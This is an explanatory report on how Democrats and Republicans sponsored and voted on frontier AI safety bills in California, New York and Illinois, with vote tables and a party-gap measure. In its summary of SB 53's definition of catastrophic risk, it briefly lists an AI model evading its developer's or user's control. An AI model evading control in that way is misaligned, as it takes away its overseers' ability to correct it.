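# Party Politics of Frontier AI Safety Bills in US State Legislatures

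## What is a frontier AI safety bill, and how can we tell whether it belongs to a party?

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed state law that places safety duties on the companies building the most capable AI models, to prevent catastrophes. Legislatures in three US states have passed such bills since 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three states, so no law could pass there without Democratic votes. Democratic control alone therefore does not make the bills a Democratic cause.

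### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Frontier models are large, general-purpose AI systems, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out tasks on a computer. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so legislators instead use the amount of computation that goes into training it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later training that modifies the model. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

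A computing threshold is a crude test. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, which had a similar threshold, argued that it could become obsolete because it might come to cover routine models and miss smaller ones that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

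The harm that these bills address is also narrow. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
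- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Brookings gives the examples of a model that designs a new biological weapon and one that organizes an attack on a power grid or the financial system. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share value. Biased hiring programs and faked videos of candidates are outside the definition altogether. States have passed many laws on such problems, but votes on those laws are poor evidence about the party politics of frontier bills.

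### What the four bills require

SB 1047 was the strictest of these bills. Its final text is reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the capability for a full shutdown and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. When judging reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of competitors. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations. Earlier, stricter drafts, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a separate regulator, the Frontier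 Model Division, and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. If it breaks the plan, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law does not ban the release of dangerous models. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". A draft in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement, one of the bill's stricter parts, before the final vote.

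New York's law exists in two versions. The legislature passed the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 in forbidding the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, which is a later bill that changes a newly signed law on terms agreed between the governor and legislature. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the operative text with definitions and duties close to California's. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. A legislator who voted yes in June 2025 therefore voted for a stricter law than the one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

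Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to the law firm alert Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent outside party. That requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists the reporting deadlines and penalties. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to the bill summary in *IL SB0315* (2026) on LegiScan, a commercial legislation tracker.

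| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (New York) | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois, signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in computing cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m yearly revenue | Developers that have spent over $100m on computing for models above 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
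| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or $500m damage in some cases | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1bn damage | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions; no release at unreasonable risk | Published and reviewed yearly; developer must follow it | Published before release; no release at unreasonable risk | Published and reviewed yearly; developer must follow it | Published and reviewed yearly |
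| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None; developer reviews its own plan yearly | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general may sue for damages, including punitive damages | Attorney general may sue for penalties | Attorney general may sue for penalties and court orders; no private lawsuits | Attorney general may sue for penalties; no private lawsuits | Civil penalties; no private lawsuits |
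| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm or imminent danger | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Source | AGORA | California Legislature | New York State Senate | New York State Senate | Davis Wright Tremaine; Skadden; Illinois Senate GOP; LegiScan |

For a model that just met SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as in New York's first text. The enacted laws set much lower maximums. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state bills generally moved away from liability and toward transparency after the veto. A Republican could have opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 without changing position, because the two bills impose very different requirements on companies.

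### Party coding and its four measures

Party coding happens when people come to see a policy as belonging to one party, whatever its content. A bill can become coded through its sponsors, the officials who attack it or the state it comes from. The content of the enacted laws would not obviously repel Republicans. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

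Four kinds of evidence help show whether this has happened. Sponsorship shows who was willing to put their name on the bill. Political scientists and advocates already use it to measure bipartisanship. The Lugar Center, for example, scores members of Congress on how often their bills attract co-sponsors from the other party and how often they co-sponsor the other party's bills. Roll-call votes show who supported the bill when it had to be decided. Speeches and official statements show the reasons politicians gave and whether they treated the issue as a contest between parties. Polls show whether Democratic and Republican voters want different things.

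These measures can disagree for ordinary reasons. When one party controls a legislature, it decides which bills get a hearing, so an ambitious bill needs a majority-party sponsor even when the minority likes it. *Describing the Data*, a chapter of an online study of legislatures, finds that the bills that pass under one-party control most often come from the controlling party, though many bipartisan bills pass too. A minority member with little enthusiasm for a bill may still vote yes when it is certain to pass, since the vote does them little harm. Speeches come from the few members who care most about the bill or want attention. Most voters know nothing about the bill and respond to a pollster's one-sentence description of it. Both parties' voters can favor a bill that divides their representatives, especially if national leaders or donors have taken sides.

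The measures can also change at different times. A president's attack on state AI laws might influence what legislators say within days, but it cannot affect their votes until another bill reaches the floor.

### The party gap

For votes, a single number is useful. The party gap is the share of voting Democrats who voted yes minus the share of voting Republicans who voted yes, in percentage points:

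**Party gap = 100 × [Democratic yes ÷ (Democratic yes + no) − Republican yes ÷ (Republican yes + no)]**

A gap of 0 means that the parties supported the bill at the same rate, and a gap of 100 means that every Democrat who voted supported it and every Republican who voted opposed it. A negative gap would mean that Republicans supported the bill at a higher rate than Democrats. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, uses a similar figure, the Partisan Direction Index, in its *Partisanship analysis of state legislative votes on 2026 legislatively referred ballot measures*.

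The party gap on a bill, meaning the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes, can depend on whether nonvoting members are counted. Suppose that in a hypothetical chamber of 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans, 57 Democrats vote yes and 3 don't vote, while 6 Republicans vote yes, 4 vote no and 10 don't vote. Among members who voted, 100% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans voted yes, a gap of 40 percentage points. Among all members, 95% of Democrats (57 of 60) and 30% of Republicans (6 of 20) voted yes, a gap of 65 points.

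If the 4 Republican opponents also stay silent, the tally becomes 63 to 0. The ordinary party gap falls from 40 to 0, as if the parties agreed completely, even though still only 6 of the 20 Republicans have supported the bill. The gap among all members stays at 65.

This matters in California because a bill there needs yes votes from a majority of all members, 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect on passage as voting no. A legislator who dislikes a bill but does not want a recorded no vote can simply not vote. But some members miss votes because they are ill or traveling, and the record seldom gives the reason. In the all-member figure, each such absence counts as opposition and, in a caucus of 20, moves the gap by 5 points. It is best to look at both figures and to be most cautious where they differ widely.

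Trackers do not record missing members uniformly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) has separate columns for "NV" and "Abs" but puts every missing member under "Abs" and shows zero under "NV", so readers cannot tell from the heading whether a member was away or chose not to vote. In Illinois, LegiScan gives the House vote on SB 315 as 110 to 0, with a zero in the third column as well, which leaves eight of the chamber's 118 seats out of the tally.

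### Majorities and labels

Democrats held roughly three quarters of the seats in both chambers in California during the votes on SB 1047 and SB 53, and about two thirds in each chamber in New York and Illinois when the RAISE Act and SB 315 passed. Newsom, Hochul and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, are all Democrats. The Carnegie Endowment also counts a Michigan bill among the significant frontier bills of 2025. Michigan had divided government in the 2025–2026 session, with Republicans controlling the House and Democrats controlling the Senate and the governorship.

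With majorities that large, a bill's passage is little evidence of how Republicans voted. A bill could pass the California Assembly with Democratic votes to spare whether every Republican voted yes or no. To tell these cases apart, we need a list of votes by name and party.

A bill can also count as bipartisan with very little support from the other party. The Washington Senate Democrats' *Almost 95 percent of bills passed in 2022 received bipartisan support* (2022) reports a count by nonpartisan staff in Washington State, where Democrats controlled both chambers. Of the 308 bills that passed, 291 had a yes vote from at least one Republican. A single Republican yes vote on a frontier bill would therefore be unremarkable. The number and share of Republicans who voted yes are much better evidence of bipartisan support.

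Sponsorship labels cause a different mistake. LegiScan calls SB 53 a "Partisan Bill (Democrat 2)", meaning that it had two Democratic sponsors, but a reader could easily think that Republicans opposed it. The same page records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 in May 2025. The label reflects neither that vote nor the eight no votes in the Senate that September.

A bipartisan label needs the same care, because legislators can join a bill late. LegiScan calls Illinois's SB 315 a "Broadly Bipartisan Bill" and lists eight Republican senators among its sponsors. Only one of them, Sue Rezin, had signed on before the Senate passed the bill on May 21, 2026. John Curran first signed on May 27, the day the House passed it without a dissenting vote, and the other six followed between May 28 and May 30. These late sponsorships are evidence of support, but they are better evidence of how Republicans regarded a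 bill that was about to become law than of who had pushed for it. New York's printed bills don't give sponsors' parties, so readers of the RAISE Act have to find them elsewhere. BillTrack50 (2025), for instance, marks one of the Senate sponsors, Tony Palumbo, as a Republican.

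## How did Democrats and Republicans vote on California's SB 1047?

Most Democratic legislators voted for SB 1047, and most Republicans either opposed it or did not vote. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and its three coauthors were also Democrats. But seven Democrats in the state Assembly voted no in August 2024, and eight Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. He did so on September 29.

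The dates and tallies below come from FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker. The counts of missing members up to July 2 come from LegiScan's *Votes*. D stands for Democrats and R for Republicans.

| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No | Not voting | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 2 | Totals only |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 5 | Totals only |
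| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 | Yes: 5 D. Not voting: 2 R |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 | Totals only |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 | 3 | Yes: 8 D. Not voting: 3 R |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 2 | Totals only |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 | Not given | Totals only |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 | Yes: 46 D, 2 R. No: 7 D, 9 R. Not voting: 9 D, 6 R |
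| August 29 | Full Senate (concurrence vote) | 30 | 9 | 1 | Totals only |

### Republican silence in the spring

Nobody voted against the bill in the first four committees that passed it, but few of the yes votes came from Republicans. On May 16, all five Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee voted yes, while both Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*. On June 18, eight Democrats on the Assembly privacy committee voted yes, while the three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, did not vote. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists all three as "Absent", which on that site does not necessarily mean they were away.

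Jones and Seyarto each voted yes once, on May 6, when they joined the Democrats in placing the bill on the "suspense file", according to LegiScan. An appropriations committee uses this file to hold bills that would cost the state money until it decides on all of them together. The vote was procedural and isn't evidence that either senator supported the bill.

### The two Senate votes

The full Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 on May 21. News reports often gave that count, which suggests near-unanimity, without mentioning that seven senators did not vote. LegiScan's list has no names, so it does not show who voted no or how each party voted. The Senate had 32 Democrats and 8 Republicans at the time. If every Democrat voted yes, then one Republican voted no and the other seven did not vote. For each Republican who voted yes, one Democrat must have voted no or not voted.

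The same arithmetic works for the concurrence vote of August 29, when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. By then, Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil had switched parties. The California State Senate (2024) listed her as a Democrat on August 6, but its *Senate Daily File* (2024) for August 29 lists her as a Republican. That left 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans, so the simplest reading is that all nine Republicans voted no and one Democrat did not vote.

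If both votes followed party lines, the party gap was 100 points each time, and the bill had no Republican support even when it passed 32 to 1. The totals are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the concurrence vote "bipartisan", but it names no Republican supporter and gives the count as 29 to 9, one yes vote short of the final count. If any Republican voted yes that day, at least one Democrat must have voted no, because there were only eight other Republicans and nine no votes.

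### The Assembly vote of August 28

For the Assembly there is no need to infer anything from totals, since the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the votes by name. Matching the names to parties gives this result:

| | Yes | No | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

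The remaining seat was vacant. The two Republicans in favor were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The nine Republicans against were Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Dixon, Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Kate Sanchez, Tri Ta and Greg Wallis. The Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia.

Among members who voted, 87% of Democrats (46 of 53) and 18% of Republicans (2 of 11) supported the bill, a party gap of about 69 points. Among all members, the shares were 74% (46 of 62) and 12% (2 of 17), a gap of about 62 points. The second gap is smaller because counting members who did not vote as non-supporters lowers the Democratic share by more points than the Republican share, since Democratic support was higher to begin with.

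The journal also indicates that most of the 15 members who did not vote could have done so and probably chose not to. Two Democrats, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on leave because of illness. The other 13 had all answered the roll call that morning, and all have recorded votes on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, each of which passed 77 to 0. One of the 13, the Democrat Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding when SB 1047 came up, but she had voted on other bills while presiding earlier that afternoon. A Democrat might have wanted to avoid offending either Wiener or the bill's opponents, and a Republican might have seen no benefit in taking a side. Leaving out only the two members who were ill gives a gap between the parties of about 65 points.

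### Why news reports gave 41 to 9

Sources report different counts for this vote. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg that evening, gave it as 41 to 9, as did the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. A later CalMatters article (2024) gave 48 to 15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49 to 15.

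The reporters probably wrote down the 41–9 count when the presiding officer announced the result. Assembly members can add or change a vote later the same day if the outcome stays the same. Seven more yes votes and seven more no votes would bring the count to the official 48–16. The counts of 48–15 and 49–15 would then come from the hours in between. A switch from yes to no by one member could explain the change from 49–15 to 48–16. But the journal records such switches on several other bills that day and none on SB 1047, so a counting error in the senator's office is also possible.

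The early count of 41 to 9 gave the bill exactly the number of votes it needed to pass, which fits the statement in ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* that it "squeaked by". The early count also understated the opposition, since it showed 82% of those voting in support, compared with 75% in the final record.

### Other party votes on the same day

A gap of 69 points is large, but California legislators often vote along party lines, so it should be compared with the gaps on other bills. The Assembly voted on dozens of bills on August 28 and recorded each vote by name. Three of them make useful comparisons. SB 942 requires large providers of generative AI to offer a tool for detecting content made by their systems. AB 2655 requires large online platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI.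 AB 1840, which is unrelated to AI, would have opened a state home-loan program to undocumented immigrants.

| Bill | Democrats: yes / no / not voting | Republicans: yes / no / not voting | Gap among those voting | Gap among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (AI detection tools) | 58 / 0 / 4 | 15 / 0 / 2 | 0 | 5 |
| SB 1047 (frontier AI safety) | 46 / 7 / 9 | 2 / 9 / 6 | 69 | 62 |
| AB 1840 (home loans) | 53 / 1 / 8 | 0 / 17 / 0 | 98 | 85 |
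| AB 2655 (election deepfakes) | 59 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 8 / 9 | 100 | 95 |

Fifteen of the 17 Republicans voted for SB 942 less than an hour before the vote on SB 1047, so they did not oppose every new duty on AI companies. All 17 voted against AB 1840, an immigration bill, including Mathis, Waldron and the party's leader in the Assembly, James Gallagher. On SB 1047, Gallagher did not vote, and barely half of his caucus voted no. Republicans therefore leaned clearly against the frontier bill but did not treat it as a test of party loyalty. Democrats were also less united on SB 1047 than on the three comparison bills. Those three bills were all from one day and were chosen to show the range of results, so they do not establish the typical gap between the parties.

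### Why Republican opposition grew after May

Very few Republicans may have voted for SB 1047 even in May, so the later rise in Senate no votes from one to nine may not reflect a loss of Republican yes votes. The three Republicans on the Assembly privacy committee went from not voting in June to voting no in August, and the Senate totals fit the same pattern. The main question is why Republicans who had not voted decided to oppose the bill openly.

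Changes to the text are a poor explanation, at least for August. The bill had become stricter in June, when the privacy committee added yearly outside audits from 2028. The committee also removed an exemption for developers who could show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. In August Wiener mostly softened it. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that he did so in response to advice from industry. The legislative summaries reproduced by CalMatters show what changed:

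- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, along with its power to charge companies fees.
- Developers would send the attorney general a statement of compliance, no longer under penalty of perjury.
- The state's labor commissioner lost the power to sue.
- The ban on releasing a model now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause critical harm, where the earlier text had "can".

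One August change made the bill stricter by moving the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026. Overall, though, the bill placed less burden on companies by the end of August than it had in July. The no votes still rose, from one in the Assembly Judiciary Committee to three in Appropriations, in the vote that adopted the softer text. Some Republicans may still have objected to the audits, which were not in the version that the Senate passed in May.

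Industry opposition fits the timing better. The privacy committee's analysis for June 18 lists nine opponents, all trade or business associations. The judiciary committee's analysis two weeks later lists more than a hundred, including IBM, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and many startups. The first no vote in any committee came at the judiciary committee's hearing on July 2. Republican loyalty alone would not explain why Irwin, a Democrat, shifted much as her Republican colleagues did. Open States records her as voting yes in the privacy committee on June 18, and she voted no on the floor ten weeks later.

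Legislators also had party cues, which are signals from allies about where their side stands. The longer list of opponents included ALEC Action, the lobbying arm of a conservative network of state legislators, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Supporters included the state council of SEIU, a large union, and a California branch of the progressive group Indivisible. Republicans could easily have seen from the two lists that more of their usual allies opposed the bill. Yet the Republican caucus did not vote as a bloc, and the best-known politicians to attack the bill that August were Democrats.

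Of the three explanations, organized industry opposition is the most convincing, because it came at the right time and affected members of both parties. Ideology and party allies probably explain why the opposition found more support among Republicans, 53% of whom voted no, than among Democrats, 11% of whom did. This judgment rests on timing, and the bill's progress may be a simpler, additional cause. Members can skip a committee vote in June with almost no consequences, but by late August the bill was one Senate vote away from the governor's desk.

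### The split among Democrats

Democrats cast 46 yes votes, five more than the 41 required, so they could have passed the bill without Republican help. In their caucus of 62, seven members voted no and another seven were present that day but did not vote on the bill. Fifteen Republicans also voted no or did not vote, so the members who declined to support SB 1047 came almost equally from the two parties.

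Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, were among the Democrats who voted for SB 1047. The committee's analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, had called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry.

The most prominent Democratic opponents sat in Congress. LAist reported that eight House members from California, all Democrats, took the unusual step of urging Newsom to veto a state bill that the legislature had not yet passed. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. In their August 15 letter, they argued that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers while doing little about harms AI was already causing. They also objected that developers would have to meet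 safety standards experts had not yet worked out, and warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Lofgren had made similar points in a letter to Wiener the week before.

Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who like Wiener represented San Francisco, joined them on August 16. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said that many in Congress shared this view. She issued her statement a day after Wiener's amendments, so the softer text had not satisfied her.

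These Democrats did not oppose AI regulation in general, but they disagreed with Wiener about which harms deserved priority, whether the science of testing models was ready to support legal duties, and which level of government should act. Wiener partly agreed on the last point. He told reporters that he would probably not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had passed its own law, but that Congress was paralyzed. The complaint about testing was harder for him to answer, because the bill required developers to judge risks that had no agreed measurements. He replied that the largest companies had already promised the White House that they would do such testing, and that the bill would turn those promises into law.

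It is unclear whether the letter changed any votes in Sacramento. Two of the seven Democrats who voted no, Low and Luz Rivas, were running that year to succeed Eshoo and Cárdenas, two House members who had signed it. This suggests that the letter influenced them, but they may have reached the same view on their own or listened to the same companies. The letter did make voting no safer for Democrats, who could point to well-known members of their party for support.

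### Newsom's veto

Newsom said at a symposium on generative AI in May that California had to respond to calls for regulation but should avoid overregulating, LAist reported. The legislature sent him the bill on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29, one day before his deadline.

Governor Newsom's veto message gave policy reasons and no partisan ones. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. A system that helps run a power grid and one that answers routine customer questions would face the same strict standards if both used a large enough model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities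 are developing.

Newsom adopted some of the opponents' arguments, but he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing, while some critics wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It kept the same computing threshold but dropped the release ban and the audits, which casts some doubt on how much his objection to the threshold had mattered. The burden on developers may have troubled him more than the method of choosing them. Or he may have found a crude threshold acceptable for a disclosure law but not for one that could stop a product's release.

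The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which meant 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The Senate's 30 yes votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. Neither chamber tried to override it. Newsom said when he announced the veto that a group of academics would help the state develop safety rules for AI. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

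## Why did California's SB 53 pass the Senate unanimously and return to eight no votes?

SB 53 changed greatly between its two Senate votes. The version the Senate passed 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025 protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. Amendments beginning in July added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, with penalties for violations. The Senate accepted the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13. All ten Republican senators had voted yes in May, and the eight no votes in September probably all came from Republicans.

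The new duties are the most likely reason the bill drew eight no votes when it returned to the Senate. The national debate over state AI laws and the rush at the end of the session may also have contributed.

### The bill that the Senate passed in May

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, about three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The spring version revived two of the less disputed parts of the vetoed bill. It barred AI companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing for a model from punishing employees who reported a critical risk to the authorities. If the legislature provided the money, it would also set up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers and startups.

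Committee analyses from March and April, reproduced by CalMatters, list no opponents. They include a partisan remark from Wiener, who said that the new federal administration was "shredding the guardrails" on advanced AI, but Republicans still supported the bill. Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, who had not voted when SB 1047 left the Senate Appropriations Committee a year earlier, both voted yes on SB 53 in committee and on the floor.

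The three senators who did not vote on May 28 were all Democrats: Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes. Every Republican and 90% of Democrats voted yes, so the party gap was 0 among those voting and −10 points among all members.

### The working group and the July rewrite

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, almost three weeks after the Senate vote. The report did not endorse any bill, but it recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

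Wiener had said early in the year that he was following the group's work. After the report appeared, his office changed the bill to match it more closely, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. The July 8 version, described in an analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee, required large developers to:

- publish a safety protocol explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them
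- publish a transparency report with each new model
- report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days
- pay civil penalties for violations, in an amount still to be decided

On July 16, the committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. It also exempted companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue.

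Industry groups began to oppose the bill at this point. By mid-July the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, were against it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The legislature then narrowed the bill to meet some of their concerns, as the committee's September 11 analysis explains:

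| | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $100m a year | $500m a year |
| Maximum penalty | $10m | $1m per violation |
| Size of catastrophe | More than 100 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
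| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology, by recommendation to the legislature |

All the changes in the table made the bill milder except the lower casualty figure, which made it stricter. The working group had favored outside assessment of models, but the final text only requires large developers to disclose how they use such assessments. The bill that returned to the Senate was weaker than the July version but far more demanding than the one senators had approved in May.

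### The votes from March to September

The names in this table come from the Senate's floor analysis for Senate votes up to May 28, CalMatters for Assembly committee votes up to August 29, and the Assembly's journal for September 12. The totals for September 11 and 13 come from LegiScan. Each entry shows yes, no and not voting, in that order. The table omits a procedural vote on April 21.

| Date (2025) | Body | Total | Democrats | Republicans | Gap among those voting | Gap among all members |
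|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13–0–2 | 10–0–1 | 3–0–1 | 0 | 16 |
| April 8 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0–0 | 11–0–0 | 2–0–0 | 0 | 0 |
| May 23 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0–1 | 5–0–0 | 1–0–1 | 0 | 50 |
| May 28 | Full Senate | 37–0–3 | 27–0–3 | 10–0–0 | 0 | −10 |
| July 1 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0–0 | 9–0–0 | 3–0–0 | 0 | 0 |
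| July 16 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0–5 | 9–0–2 | 1–0–3 | 0 | 57 |
| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1–3 | 11–0–0 | 0–1–3 | 100 | 100 |
| September 11 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 12–1–2 | Totals only | Totals only | Unknown | Unknown |
| September 12 | Full Assembly | 59–7–14 | 55–0–5 | 4–7–9 | 64 | 72 |
| September 13 | Full Senate (concurrence vote) | 29–8–3 | Probably 29–0–1 | Probably 0–8–2 | Probably 100 | Probably 97 |

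The individual votes are more useful than the committee gaps, because each gap is based on only two to four Republicans and one member's choice can move it by 25 points or more. On July 1, a week before the safety duties were added to the bill, Republicans Diane Dixon, Alexandra Macedo and Kate Sanchez all voted yes in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. On July 16, with the duties in the bill, Dixon voted yes in the privacy committee, but Macedo, Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson did not vote. David Tangipa cast the first no vote on August 29 in the Appropriations Committee, where the other three Republicans did not vote.

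The privacy committee heard the bill again on September 11 because of the latest amendments and passed it 12 to 1. The committee had eleven Democrats and four Republicans in July. If its membership had not changed by September, at least one Republican voted yes, most likely Dixon, who supported the bill on the floor the next day.

The bill history in the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) records the July 16 vote as 9 to 0, but the roll call lists ten names in favor.

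### The Assembly vote of September 12

The Assembly passed the final text 59 to 7 late on a Friday night, and its journal lists the votes by name. Four Republicans voted yes: Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Sanchez. All seven no votes came from Republicans: DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Macedo, Tangipa and Greg Wallis. The other nine Republicans and five Democrats did not vote.

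Those 14 members were probably present for the vote. All of them answered the roll call that afternoon, 13 voted on the bill just before SB 53, and all 14 voted on the second bill after it. As with SB 1047, many Republicans apparently chose not to record a position.

| Assembly floor vote | SB 1047 (August 2024) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats: yes / no / not voting | 46 / 7 / 9 | 55 / 0 / 5 |
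| Republicans: yes / no / not voting | 2 / 9 / 6 | 4 / 7 / 9 |
| Gap among those voting | 69 | 64 |
| Gap among all members | 62 | 72 |

Support was higher for the milder bill in both parties, but the two gaps moved in opposite directions. Among all members, the share voting yes rose from 74% to 92% for Democrats and from 12% to 20% for Republicans. The all-member gap widened because support rose more among Democrats.

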